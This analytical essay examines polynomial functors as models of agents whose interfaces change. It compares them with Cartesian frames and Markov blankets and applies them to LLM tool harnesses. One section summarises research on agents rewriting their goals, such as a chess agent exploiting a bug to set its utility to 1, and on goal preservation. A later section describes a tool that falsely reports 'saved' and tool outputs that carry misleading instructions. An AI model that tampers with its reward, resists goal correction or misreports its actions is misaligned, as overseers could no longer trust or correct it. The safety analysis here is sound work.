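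The agent also needs a rule for choosing, which need not be to maximize average reward. Active inference gives weight to information as well as preferred outcomes. In *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026), for example, an agent chooses where to place masses on a beam. It first chooses positions that reveal how the beam responds, then, as its uncertainty falls, positions that bend the beam as far as possible. In the coin problem, the sensor supplies about 0.53 bits of information. An agent that valued each bit as much as a correct guess would install the sensor even with a penalty of 0.5 for doing so, whereas an agent that cared only about reward would not.

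Spivak's treatment of chess shows that a tree can represent one kind of goal, always having something to do, without numbers. The complete behaviours on the chess tree are White's strategies for never running out of legal moves. White has such a strategy exactly when Black cannot force a position in which White has no move. The tree does not rank these strategies. To allow for strategies that lose, Spivak adds a position for defeat at every node. Only the label, and nothing in the polynomial, then marks defeat as worse than any other position.

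A tree also shows who controls a change. The sensor arrives whenever the agent chooses "install", because that output has only one direction. The stem cell had no such control over its death signal. Control can also be shared, as when the installation sometimes fails and the agent may try again. The first interface then becomes $y^2 + 2$, where "install" has one direction for success, which leads to $y^2$, and one for failure, which leads back to the start. If the agent loses 0.2 on each attempt and each attempt succeeds half the time, it loses 0.4 on average before the sensor works, and installing is worth no more than guessing.

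### Is every invention already on the list?

The modeller wrote the sensor's $y^2$ into the tree before the agent did anything, as with the prosthetic limb, so an agent on a tree seems to choose from options the modeller has already specified. It never invents a sensor or discovers that one is possible.

One reply is that a type can include possibilities that nobody knows about. The type of whole numbers contains numbers that nobody has ever written down. The rules of chess fix the entire game tree, yet players still discover new strategies in it. Similarly, the modeller's tree may contain a branch that the agent has no belief about.

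The reply works well for discovery. Suppose the agent in the coin problem thinks there is an even chance that the sensor is a dud whose readings are random. A working sensor and a dud have the same interface, $y^2$, so the tree is the same for both. An agent that follows the reading will be right with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. Subtracting the sensor's cost of 0.2 leaves 0.5, no better than guessing. If the agent keeps the sensor for many tosses and learns each result, it can discover which kind it has, even though the interface was on the list from the start.

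However, an agent whose beliefs don't cover a future interface still needs a program that can respond to it. A complete behaviour on a tree gives a response to every input that might arrive, including inputs from sensors the agent has never had. Those responses can come from a general learning rule, much as an infant can learn from a toy it has never seen, but the rule must already apply to the new signals.

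Learning systems are often built with a limit of this kind. In the beam experiment, the agent's model has unassigned "reserve" slots for contexts it might need to distinguish, and the number of slots limits how complex the model can become. Agents with more slots than they needed inferred the context about as accurately as agents with the right number, and bent the beam about as well. If there had been more contexts than slots, the agent could not have told all of them apart.

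To allow for invention, the modeller can try to include every possible interface in the list. One way is to let the agent enter a code for its next interface. The agent starts with the interface $3y$, whose outputs are "0", "1" and "done". Every polynomial with finitely many positions and directions has a finite binary code, which the agent can enter one digit at a time. When it outputs "done", the tree moves to the polynomial it has encoded, plus one extra position, $y$, that lets it begin a new design. Every interface along the way is finite, and the agent can reach any finite interface. The modeller doesn't have to predict which ones anyone will want.

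This answers the complaint that the catalogue is too short, but a tree that lets an agent become anything of finite size contains no information about what the agent could really become. A cell on this tree could spell $y^{1000}$ and at once distinguish a thousand signals without growing a receptor. The polynomial also doesn't determine whether those signals are sounds or magnetic fields. An inventor's difficulty is finding an arrangement of matter that turns something in the world into a usable signal, and in this tree that problem is already solved.

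So a modeller has to choose between a short list, which may be realistic but leaves out inventions nobody has thought of, and an unlimited one, which includes every invention but doesn't distinguish the workable ones. Either way, the modeller needs information from outside the polynomial about what can be built, so the mathematics describes the consequences of an invention much better than the act of inventing. Probability models have a similar limitation, because their possible outcomes have to be specified before they can assign odds to them.

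### Agents that rewrite their policies or goals

An older line of work on self-modification keeps the interface fixed and lets the agent change what is behind it. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, since it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and looked for cases where it fails.

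In their first model, an action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other names the policy that the agent will follow at the next step. A policy is a rule that takes the whole history so far to the next action. If $W$ is the set of world actions, $N$ the set of names and $E$ the set of percepts, or possible observations, the agent's interface is the monomial

$$(W \times N)\,y^E.$$

It never changes. Orseau and Ring had studied similar models in 2011 and 2012, with programs or codes in place of named policies.

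An agent that chooses policies by name cannot choose from among all of them, a limit like the one on the meta-agent's interface. Policies respond to histories, which contain the names of earlier policies, and Everitt and colleagues show that there are always more policies than names. If the names are computer programs, the agent can choose only policies that some program carries out.

Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary learning as self-modification. A standard learning program may act differently in the same situation after more experience, but it follows a single policy that takes its history into account. This distinction is less clear in polynomial systems. If we store the history and the name of the current policy in the agent's state, a policy-modifying agent becomes an ordinary system on $Wy^E$ with one fixed update rule. **Poly** can therefore already describe how an agent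 rewrites its policy. Everitt and colleagues add an account of when an agent would want to do so.

Their second model lets the agent replace its utility function, the rule it uses to score histories. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug allows it to submit a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1, so it can score perfectly without playing well.

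We can add such a command to the coin problem. Suppose the agent may, at no cost, rewrite its goal so that every guess counts as correct, and then face the original choice between installing and guessing. An agent with the new goal would guess at once, since it has no use for a sensor. By the original goal, that guess is worth only 0.5. Whether the agent rewrites its goal depends on how it evaluates the future:

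| How the agent evaluates the future | Keep the goal and install | Rewrite the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever goal it will have then | 0.7 | 1 | Rewrite |
| By its present goal, without foreseeing that its behaviour will change | 0.7 | 0.7 | Either |
| By its present goal, and foreseeing the change | 0.7 | 0.5 | Keep and install |

Everitt and colleagues prove that self-modification is harmless only for the kind of agent in the last row. Hibbard showed earlier that such an agent has at least one best policy that does not modify itself. Their stronger result covers every best policy, so safety does not depend on how the agent breaks ties. The designer also does not have to penalise self-modification, which might discourage useful changes such as faster code that behaves the same way.

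None of this appears in a polynomial tree. With the new command, the coin problem starts with $2y + 2$, and "rewrite" leads to the original tree, which starts with $y + 2$. That tree is the same whether the agent still wants to guess correctly or now counts every guess as correct. All three agents in the table also have the same interfaces at every node. A polynomial therefore doesn't determine whether an agent will want a change or whether it will keep its goals afterward.

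The theorem does not cover changes of interface either. Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent perceives cannot depend on its self-modifications. Installing a sensor is meant to change what the agent perceives, so it breaks this assumption if it counts as a self-modification. A modeller using their framework would have to treat the installation as an ordinary action on the world and include the sensor's readings among the percepts from the start, just as the padded eyelid included light that a shut eye could not see.

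A change of interface can also make it unclear what it means for an agent to keep its goal. A utility function scores histories of particular actions and percepts, so it is undefined for a history that contains a new percept. For example, if an agent values light over dark and a new eye lets it receive red, green and dark, someone has to decide how to score histories that contain green.

Polynomials can help a little here. A map from the old interface, $y^2$, to the new one, $y^3$, sends each new input back to an old one. If red and green both go back to light, the agent can score its new experiences by its old goal. But there are $2^3 = 8$ such maps, and some send green back to dark, so the scores depend on which map is used. The map doesn't help the agent score a new output, because it sends old outputs forward to new ones. If the agent's old goal ranks walking above standing still, for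 example, the map gives it no score for riding a bicycle.

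## How does this compare with other formal accounts of where an agent ends?

In every model so far, the modeller decided what belonged to the eye and what to the world before writing down a polynomial. Real agents are made of matter and surrounded by other matter, with no boundary specified in advance.

### Agents without a given boundary

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two agents. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only on a screen and affects only through a controller. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same materials as her surroundings, is smaller than they are, and can alter herself. She also has no well-defined input and output channels.

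Alexei resembles AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and acts to earn the most reward on average. No computer could run AIXI, so AIXI can't appear in any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". A system on a polynomial or a polynomial tree is dualistic too, because the modeller specifies its channels in advance.

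This assumption settles questions that Emmy finds hard. Suppose she can take five dollars or ten, and already knows that she will take the five. If she estimates the value of the ten by conditioning on taking it, she divides by the probability that she takes it, which is zero. The problem doesn't arise on a polynomial interface, because the modeller has to specify how the environment responds to every position, including those the system never shows.

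An agent that has copies may be unsure where its boundary lies. Suppose two robots run Emmy's program, have had the same experiences, and must each answer "left" or "right". If we draw a box around one robot and treat the other's answer as input, the interface is $2y^2$. This interface has four possible memoryless environments, and in the actual one, the input always matches the robot's answer. If we draw a box around both robots, the interface is $2y$, with outputs "both left" and "both right". Demski and Garrabrant point out that Emmy might think she controls one copy or both, depending on where she draws her boundary. The polynomials describe both boxes equally well and give no reason to prefer either.

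### One world, many frames

Garrabrant's own approach makes the line between agent and environment part of the description instead of part of the world. As Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define it, a Cartesian frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function

$$\cdot\,\colon A \times E \to W.$$

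The function gives the world that results from each pair of options. Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, uses an agent who decides whether to carry an umbrella:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| **No umbrella** | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

An agent controls a fact if it has one option that guarantees the fact and another that rules it out. This agent controls whether it carries an umbrella. It can guarantee staying dry, but it doesn't control whether it stays dry, because it can't guarantee getting wet.

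The agent observes a fact if it can combine any two of its options into a policy that follows one when the fact holds and the other when it doesn't. The agent in the table can't observe rain, because the table has no row for "umbrella only if it rains". If the agent looks out of the window first, the frame gains that row and another for "umbrella only if it's sunny", and the agent can then observe rain.

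If the environment has at least one option, no agent can both observe and control the same fact. To observe and control whether it carries an umbrella, the umbrella agent would need the policy "carry an umbrella if and only if I'm not carrying one". Garrabrant takes this result as a hint of time, since whatever an agent observes must in some sense come before what it controls. The frame doesn't represent time explicitly, and an option may cover a single moment or a whole life.

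The same four worlds can be described by other frames. Transposing the table makes the weather the agent, and a frame with one row and four columns describes a bystander who affects nothing. A polynomial doesn't include a set $W$ of worlds, so a modeller who wants two polynomials to represent two divisions of one world has to specify that separately.

Frames can also divide a world in ways that no physical boundary could. Garrabrant (2022), in *Boundaries vs Frames*, distinguishes a boundary, which sorts objects into inside and outside, from a frame, which splits the states of the world into two independent factors. For example, two light switches have four joint states. A frame can split these in six ways into an agent with two options and an environment with two. In two of the six, one switch is the agent and the other is the environment. In the other four, either the agent or the environment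 is whether the switches match, which isn't located in either switch. Garrabrant wants to cover such cases because genes, memes and algorithms don't occupy a fixed set of atoms.

Frames still separate the agent from its environment, and they assume the agent has options to choose from. This makes the separation easy to redraw, but it doesn't explain how a physical system comes to have those options.

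### Subagents and precommitment

To compare agents in one world, Garrabrant and colleagues use maps between frames. A map from a frame $(A, E, \cdot)$ to a frame $(B, F, \star)$ sends the first agent's options forward by a function $g\colon A \to B$ and the second agent's environments back by a function $h\colon F \to E$, subject to

$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f.$$

Both routes must lead to the same world. The first agent is a subagent of the second if every environment $e$ in $E$ equals $h(f)$ for some such map and some $f$ in $F$.

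*Subagents of Cartesian Frames* (2020) gives two examples of subagents under this definition. A football player is a subagent of the team, and the player's environment includes the teammates as well as the rival side and the referee. An agent who has made a precommitment is also a subagent of the agent before the commitment, because the commitment removes some of the options.

For example, a driver can take the seaside road or the highway, and then discovers a country road. These numbers from Garrabrant and colleagues show how much the driver likes each result:

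| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **Highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Country** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If she promises never to take the country road, she deletes the bottom row. The resulting agent is a subagent of the original and faces the same weather with fewer choices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every case of subagency combines these two relations. The larger agent first gives up some options, and the smaller agent is then a member of the team that remains.

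Two agents can each be a subagent of the other. Suppose Alice can choose cake, choose pie, or let Bob decide. She is a subagent of the team of Alice and Bob, which can choose cake or pie, because she is one of its members. If she commits to not letting Bob decide, she has the same two options as the team, so the team is also a subagent of Alice.

Polynomials distinguish the two relations, since a map out of a tensor joins the players into a team, while a commitment removes positions. If the driver learns the weather only after choosing her road, her commitment shrinks her interface from $3y^3$ to $2y^3$. A polynomial tree can also specify the round in which she commits and what led to it, whereas the frame contains only the remaining rows.

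### The pieces of a translation

Nobody appears to have published a translation between Cartesian frames and polynomial functors. Most of what a translation needs is in work connecting polynomials to dialectica categories, which Valeria de Paiva introduced to model logic. Niu (2022), in *Dialectica categories and polynomial functors (Part 1)*, labels every pair of a position and a direction at that position. An ordinary polynomial is the case with only one label. Niu also defines a category of labelled matrices. If the labels are possible worlds, with no arrows from one world to another, these matrices and their maps are exactly Cartesian frames and the maps between them. Niu doesn't mention Cartesian frames.

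Niu's construction turns a labelled polynomial into a matrix. The positions become the rows and the sections, which are the memoryless environments, become the columns. Each entry is the label on the direction that the section picks. The eye, $y^2 + y$, has two positions and two sections:

| | Light when open | Dark when open |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | open, light | open, dark |
| **Shut** | shut, tick | shut, tick |

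The shut eye's single input has become a repeated entry. Niu's reverse construction gives every position one direction per column, so it produces the padded eyelid $2y^2$ again, with both of the shut eye's directions labelled "tick". A frame can therefore represent inputs that depend on position, but only by listing unused alternatives and giving them the same result.

Maps between frames are also much stricter than maps between polynomials. The interface $2y^2$ has 64 maps to itself in **Poly**, one for each of the two-state machines on the padded eye. The umbrella table has only the identity map to itself, because its four worlds are all different and a map must preserve them. A map of polynomials describes how to connect two systems, while a map of frames compares two descriptions of the same events.

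Wiring causes another difficulty. *Monoidal Structures on Generalized Polynomial Categories* (Dorta, Jarvis and Niu, 2023) extends the tensor to labelled polynomials, but only when there is a rule for combining two labels into one. Costs can be added, but two possible worlds don't usually combine into a third. Frames have their own tensor, but it forms a team from two agents who already share a world rather than building a larger world from separate parts.

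The lack of built-in time matters most for an agent that can choose whether to look. An eye that runs for two rounds has six possible plans. In two of them, it starts shut and then either opens or stays shut. To observe the first round's light in Garrabrant's sense, the eye would need to combine these two into the plan "start shut, then open only if it was light". It can't, because a shut eye receives only a tick. So an eye that is free to shut doesn't count as observing the light. If it commits to starting open, it keeps four of the six plans and does observe the light. The polynomial $y^2 + y$ represents the same situation more directly.

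Frames handle exchanging agent and environment better than polynomials do. Frames are the same objects as Chu spaces, and *The 2-Chu-Dialectica construction and the polycategory of multivariable adjunctions* (2018) notes that the Chu construction was introduced to produce \*-autonomous categories, where every object has a dual and taking the dual twice returns the original. The dual of a frame is its transposed table. Spivak and Srinivasan, in *What kind of linearly distributive category do polynomial functors form?*, show that **Poly** is not \*-autonomous. Its closest equivalent to a swap is $[p,y]$, the interface of an environment that responds to $p$. For the eye this is $2y^2$, and repeating the operation gives $4y^2$ instead of the original $y^2 + y$. A polynomial puts output before input, so exchanging the two sides also disturbs their order.

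### Markov blankets

In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant also considers thick boundaries, where the inside and the outside share a border. Once the state of the border is known, the inside and the outside place no further limits on each other. Active inference uses a probabilistic version of this idea, the Markov blanket. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) divides a whole system into external states $\eta$, internal states $\mu$, and blanket states $b = (s, a)$. The sensory states $s$ carry influence inward and the active states $a$ carry it outward. The defining condition is

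$$p(\mu, \eta \mid b) = p(\mu \mid b)\,p(\eta \mid b).$$

Given the blanket, the inside contains no further information about the outside.

Suppose a thermostat's internal estimate depends on the weather only through its thermometer. When the thermometer reads "warm", the estimate is "warm" 80 percent of the time, whatever the weather. If a draught also reaches the circuit, that share might be 90 percent on warm days and 60 percent on cold ones. The thermometer is then no longer a complete Markov blanket, and the modeller has to add the draught. Measurements can reveal the omission even if the modeller had never thought of draughts.

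In *Structured Active Inference*, St Clere Smithe describes an explicit interface as "vastly generalizing" the Markov blanket. The earlier *Polynomial Life* makes a more cautious prediction, that polynomials will make uses of the term "blanket" precise where they depart from the standard use in Bayesian networks (diagrams of the dependencies between random variables).

The stronger claim is right about structure. A blanket with fixed sets of active and sensory states corresponds to a monomial, and a polynomial lets the set of possible sensory states depend on the active state. Polynomial interfaces also come with rules for wiring them together and nesting them.

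A polynomial doesn't include probabilities, but a version of the blanket condition holds when two systems interact only through it, start independently and have separate sources of noise. Each system's next state then depends only on its current state, its own noise and the signals exchanged, so the systems' histories are independent given the complete record of signals. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) states the blanket condition in this form, for whole paths of blanket states.

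The current signals alone may not be enough to make what is inside an agent independent of what is outside. If two people exchange a phone number and then fall silent, an observer can't learn the number from the silence, but one person's memory still predicts the other's. The two memories become independent only when the observer also knows what the people said earlier. An agent with a memory can therefore have a clear interface without having a blanket at each moment.

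### Stipulated or discovered?

The guarantee holds because the modeller has ruled out any other route between the two systems. If the real thermostat is exposed to a draught that the model leaves out, the polynomial still correctly describes a thermostat without the draught, but not the real one. With a Markov blanket, the modeller can in principle start from measurements of the whole system and look for variables that separate one part from the rest.

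In practice, the statistics may leave the modeller a lot of choice about where to draw the boundary. *On Bayesian Mechanics* says that a Markov blanket "is not special" and that a large enough system must have at least a weak one, based on a conjecture about sparsely connected systems. If blankets are that common, finding one around a group of variables is poor evidence that the group is an agent. The modeller also has to choose the variables before testing them, so looking for a boundary in the statistics still starts with a stipulation.

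Polynomials do allow one test of whether a system divides into parts. *Structured Active Inference* notes that a system on $p \otimes q$ may not split into a system on $p$ and a system on $q$. For example, suppose two lamps each have their own switch, and a hidden wire makes the left lamp show the last setting of the right switch. The joint interface is $2y^2 \otimes 2y^2 = 4y^4$. No pair of separate lamps behaves like this, since the left lamp could respond only to its own switch. An engineer can therefore discover that a division is wrong, but only after proposing it herself.

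### A new sensor and a lost limb

The three accounts suit different questions about an agent whose body changes:

| Account | When it gains a sensor | When it loses a limb |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian frame | Which facts can its choices now depend on? | Which facts can it no longer bring about? |
| Polynomial tree | What caused the change, and which signals can arrive next? | Which outputs remain, and how must the wiring change? |
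| Markov blanket | Does the device carry influence between inside and outside? | Does the detached limb now belong to the outside? |

The umbrella agent shows how a frame can describe gaining a sensor. The agent has two options before it gets a window and four afterwards. The old agent is a subagent of the new one, equivalent to an agent that has a window but commits to ignoring it. The new agent also controls two more facts, including whether its umbrella matches the weather.

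Cartesian frames model the loss of a limb less well. If the agent without a window loses the arm that holds the umbrella, only the row "no umbrella" remains. A promise never to carry an umbrella would delete the same row, so the injury and the promise produce the same frame. The agent also counts as observing the rain, because with only one option it can trivially follow any conditional policy. Garrabrant accepts this consequence, since observation in a frame means what an agent can condition its choices on.

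A polynomial tree can distinguish the injury from the vow if they arise from different outputs and inputs. It is less help in deciding whether a prosthetic arm with its own motor is part of the person or a tool. The modeller can draw a box around the person alone or around the person and the arm, but has to choose which box is the agent. A frame doesn't settle that either. However, the modeller can move the arm's choices from the agent to the environment without changing any possible world, which makes the two descriptions easy to compare.

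With a blanket, the modeller could look for an answer in measurements of the person and the arm, provided the arm has been active. If a sensor never varies during the record, including it in the blanket doesn't affect the test. An amputation happens only once, and the measurements before and after it may support different blankets, so the modeller has to decide where to split the record.

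## Has the approach been used to build or check AI agents?

A programmer who wants to run a system on a changing interface needs a language in which the type of an input can depend on the output before it. Bartosz Milewski met this requirement in a program that takes the leaves off a tree as a list and puts new ones in their place. The new list must be as long as the old one. If each leaf holds a value from a set $L$, the interface is

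$$\sum_{n} L^n y^{L^n},$$

because a tree with $n$ leaves shows $n$ values and then accepts $n$ values. Milewski first tried Haskell, which has some support for dependent types, but got bogged down and switched to Idris, where the types keep track of both sizes.

In a 2020 research proposal, the Topos Institute recommended **Poly** partly because it can be "easily embedded into a computer language like Idris". Spivak's notes for the March 2020 talk open with a reminder to put Idris code on the board. In Agda, a related language, one line defines a polynomial as a type of positions and a type of directions for each position. A Scala library, listed on the package index Scaladex, provides interfaces of one, two or three terms, maps between them, and the tensor.

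### A refrigerator in Catlab

Catlab is a library for category theory in the programming language Julia. Aguinaldo, Brown and Perin (2021), in *Polynomial functors in Catlab*, used it to model a refrigerator that holds up to four drinks. At each step someone may add a drink and someone may take one. When the refrigerator is empty, the only choice is whether to add. When it is full, the only choice is whether to take. Otherwise both choices are open, which makes four combinations, so the interface is

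$$y^4 + 2y^2.$$

The code lists five states, each with the position it shows and an update rule. The refrigerator starts with one drink. If a guest takes that drink and nobody adds another, the refrigerator moves to its "add" position, where the next input can't be a request for a drink.

Aguinaldo and colleagues covered only a restricted class of polynomials and left mode-dependent wiring for future work. Their software could represent one system whose inputs vary, but not yet a group of systems that rewire themselves.

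### Programs that call other programs

*Compositional Program Verification with Polynomial Functors in Dependent Type Theory* is about checking programs rather than running them. It uses the convention introduced earlier, in which a map of polynomials is a program that answers one call by making exactly one other call.

Most programs make either no calls or several, and choose each call based on earlier replies. The paper therefore replaces $q$, the interface the program calls, with the free monad on $q$, the collection of decision trees built from calls to $q$. Each node is a call, each branch from it is a possible reply, and each leaf is a final answer. Every path must reach a leaf. A program that implements $p$ by calling $q$ assigns one of these trees to each argument of $p$.

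One example produces the Fibonacci numbers from a store that holds a pair of numbers. If $S$ is the set of pairs, the store has the interface

$$y^S + Sy.$$

The first term is the call "get", which returns the stored pair. The second is "put", which takes a new pair and returns only an acknowledgement. Each time someone asks for a number, the program does the following:

1. It calls "get" and receives a pair $(x, z)$.
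2. It calls "put" with the pair $(z, x + z)$.
3. It returns $x$.

Starting from $(0, 1)$, the results are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. A single map of polynomials can't do this, because it makes only one call. It could read the pair and return the first number, but it would never update the store, so it would return 0 every time.

The paper then adds contracts, which give each argument a precondition and each result a postcondition. Verifying a program means proving that it meets its own contract, assuming that everything it calls meets theirs. The main theorem is that these proofs combine in the same way as the programs, so an engineer who wires verified programs together gets a proof about the whole without starting again. Agda has checked the entire development.

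How much a proof guarantees depends on the contract. The paper's contract for a program that joins two lists completely determines the answer. Its contract for the Fibonacci program requires only that each result be some Fibonacci number, so the one-call version that always returns 0 would also pass.

An appendix extends the method to programs that call two interfaces at once. Its rules prevent a program from using the same interface in two places at once, so they would stop two parts of an agent from writing to the same file simultaneously. The paper mentions machine learning models among the opaque components that make such methods valuable, but its worked examples are about lists and numbers. Its interfaces also don't change over time, since a machine accepts the same calls after answering one as it did before.

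### Genes and agents

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, applies polynomials directly to agents built on large language models. The basic unit is a capability, such as searching a database. Its positions are the messages or actions it can produce, and the directions at each one are the observations that can follow. A gene has a polynomial of the same form, where the positions are the proteins it can express and the directions at each one are the available regulatory signals. An agent combines many capabilities with shared memory and error handling, as a cell combines many genes with shared machinery.

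Banu's central proposition is that genes and capabilities are objects of the same mathematical kind. The proof is that their definitions have the same form. Eyes, stopwatches and refrigerators also have that form, so the proposition gives no special reason to expect genes to be a good guide to agents. Banu calls the correspondence "a shared interface semantics, not an isomorphism" and does not claim that genes and agents work by the same mechanism or fail in the same ways.

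The accompanying Python software, Operon, has 1,813 tests and 116 examples. A developer connects agents with wires of seven types, including text, images and approvals, and the design allows a wire only between ports of the same type. Banu measured several of the software's safeguards in simulations with 100 random seeds:

| Safeguard | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trying several repairs on malformed output | 56.2% recovered | 5.5% when the output had to match exactly |
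| Returning the error message before a retry | 99.6% recovered | 68.0% when retrying blindly |
| Flagging agents whose behaviour has shifted | 100% detected | 0.4% false alarms |

Banu warns that these figures do not estimate how often real systems fail. They also do not test the polynomials, because a developer could return an error message before a retry without knowing any category theory. In live trials with commercial models, guidance improved the quality of multi-stage systems by 6.2 percent and had no effect on single agents. Banu adds that one capable model often produces better work than a multi-stage pipeline.

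The theorems in the paper also rest mostly on other mathematics. One concerns an agent whose actions need approval from a second agent. If the first errs 10 percent of the time and the second independently misses 10 percent of those errors, a bad action gets through 1 percent of the time. If the two failures have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5 percent. The wiring diagram shows that a bad action gets through only when both agents fail, but the percentages come from ordinary probability theory.

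The software's general state machine also lacks the changing interface that a polynomial can describe. It has one type for all outputs and one type for all inputs, so its interface is a monomial, and the developer has to check separately that each reply fits the action before it. Another function compares two machines by running both on the same finite sequence of inputs. This test can prove that the machines differ but, as with the padded eye, not that they will always agree.

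### Polynomial functors of another kind

*Categorical Foundations of AI Agents* (Wang, 2026) uses the term "polynomial functor" in a related but different sense. Wang builds functors from constants, sums, products and fixed exponents. On ordinary sets, these would all be polynomials in Niu and Spivak's sense. However, Wang's functors act on ordered sets of labelled steps, and the largest class also includes the operation that takes a set to the set of its subsets.

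That operation is not a polynomial. Sets with 0, 1 and 2 elements have 1, 2 and 4 subsets. A polynomial that equals 1 at 0 and 2 at 1 must be $1 + y^n$ for some $n \geq 1$. At 2 it equals $1 + 2^n$, which is odd and so can't be 4.

Wang uses the functors to define when two processes behave alike. Wang models an agent as a collection of labelled steps, some of which must come before others. Its steps and labels are part of its definition, so its interface doesn't change. Wang also separates an "intelligence phase", in which a user and a language model draw up a workflow, from an "execution phase", in which agents carry it out. An agent that gains a tool halfway through a task doesn't fit this division well.

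The definitions also need a correction. As printed, a map must preserve order in both directions, so it cannot send two different steps to the same one. But Wang states that every workflow has a map to a single-step workflow. The proof that maps compose uses only one direction, and dropping the other would remove the contradiction.

### An agent whose tools change

A language-model agent usually works in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, a surrounding program called the harness runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model. The Model Context Protocol is a standard that harnesses use to discover and call tools provided by other programs, called tool servers. In the protocol's 2025 versions, a tool server can notify the harness that its list of tools has changed, and the harness can then fetch the new list.

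Banu's software handles a similar change inside one system. An agent can acquire a tool from a registry while it runs and release it later. Each tool declares the permissions it needs. If the developer has limited the agent's permissions, the agent can acquire only tools that need nothing beyond those limits. For example, an agent restricted to reading files can't acquire a tool that needs network access. Banu describes the acquisition as extending the agent's positions and directions but does not calculate the new polynomial.

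For a small session, we can calculate it. Let $F$ be a set of file names and $T$ the set of texts. At first the agent can read a file, request a tool for writing, or finish. Its interface is

$$Fy^T + y^2 + 1,$$

where the two replies to the request are "granted" and "refused". Once it has the writing tool, the interface becomes

$$Fy^T + FTy^2 + y + 1.$$

The new term $FTy^2$ is a call that names a file, supplies a text and receives "saved" or "failed". The term $y$ is a call that gives the tool back. The whole polynomial tree has these branches:

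| Tools held | Call | Reply | Tools held next |
|---|---|---|---|
| read | read a file | any text | read |
| read | request the writing tool | granted | read and write |
| read | request the writing tool | refused | read |
| read and write | read a file | any text | read and write |
| read and write | write to a file | saved or failed | read and write |
| read and write | give back the writing tool | acknowledged | read |

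"Finish" has no reply in either case, so the tree ends there.

A type checker given this tree would reject a harness that could send a "write" call before the server had granted the tool or after the agent had given it back. It would also reject a harness with no instructions for handling a refusal. St Clere Smithe's structured active inference would put the same kind of restriction on an agent's plans.

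The checker can't examine the model's requests in the same way, because the model generates them only when the system runs. The model may output a write request at any time, and a well-typed harness then has to reject it or treat it as one of the available calls, much as a mask blocks invalid actions in reinforcement learning.

The tree also assumes that the list changes only when the agent asks. If the server withdraws the writing tool on its own initiative, the agent may send a "write" call before the notice arrives. The call therefore needs a third reply, "no such tool", and its term becomes $FTy^3$. The tree then describes the tools the agent believes it has, and it no longer rules out calls to a missing tool. As in the building-design problem, the agent has to be able to make a call that the other side refuses.

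### A tool that misreports its results

Suppose the writing tool replies "saved" but stores nothing. "Saved" is one of the two permitted replies, so the type check passes. It would also pass if someone replaced the tool with one that emails the text to a stranger, because a tool with the same arguments and replies contributes the same term. Text containing false information, or instructions meant to mislead the model, is a valid reply to "read".

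The contracts in *Compositional Program Verification with Polynomial Functors in Dependent Type Theory* are not strong enough to solve this. For example, a store could acknowledge every "put" from the Fibonacci program and then discard the new pair. The contract requires the store to return consecutive Fibonacci numbers as long as every pair written to it consists of consecutive Fibonacci numbers. The faulty store meets this contract because it always returns $(0, 1)$, and the proof about the program still holds even though the program returns 0 forever.

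The paper's contract does not require "get" to return the last pair written. A contract with that requirement would have to change after each call, but the paper uses one contract for every call. The session types of Fu, Xi and Das can express such a rule because a queue's type includes its current contents. A polynomial tree with a contract at each node could also express it.

Even then, someone has to prove that the tool meets the contract. If the tool runs on another company's server, the harness developer usually can't see its code and so has to assume that it does. The harness can test this by reading each file back after writing it, but if the same server handles both calls, the server could return a temporary copy that was never saved to disk.

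### Would ordinary types have been enough?

Ordinary typed interfaces do most of the checking in these examples. A schema, which lists the fields a call must contain, catches a "write" call with no file name. Looking up the tool in the current list catches a call to a missing tool, but only when the call happens. A developer can catch that mistake in the harness before it runs by using session types or the state machines in the Idris tutorial, neither of which needs **Poly**. In Banu's software, matching labels on wires and comparing sets of permissions are also ordinary checks, and the polynomials mainly provide a vocabulary.

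Maps between trees are a little more useful. Suppose a developer wants to try out the agent without letting it change any files. She can map the agent's tree to a constant tree on $Fy^T + 1$, which allows only reading and finishing. The map turns each "write" into a read of the same file and returns "saved" to the agent whatever the reply. It also grants the request for the writing tool without passing it on. No "write" call can leave the system, whatever the model produces, because the outer interface has no position for one. The definition of a map also requires her to handle every call at every later stage. An ordinary adapter with access only to the reading tool would give the same protection, but she would have to keep track of the stages separately.

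The strongest case for the approach is the theorem that proofs combine along with programs. Ordinary types can show that two components fit together, but not that the list they produce is correct. Contracts could show that without polynomials, and the paper relates its machines to an earlier account of programs with side effects. The polynomials contribute one rule for combining interfaces, programs and proofs. For an AI agent, this would help most with the harness, where developers can inspect the code and write contracts for it. To include the model as a component, someone would have to state what its replies must satisfy, then either prove that they do or assume it.
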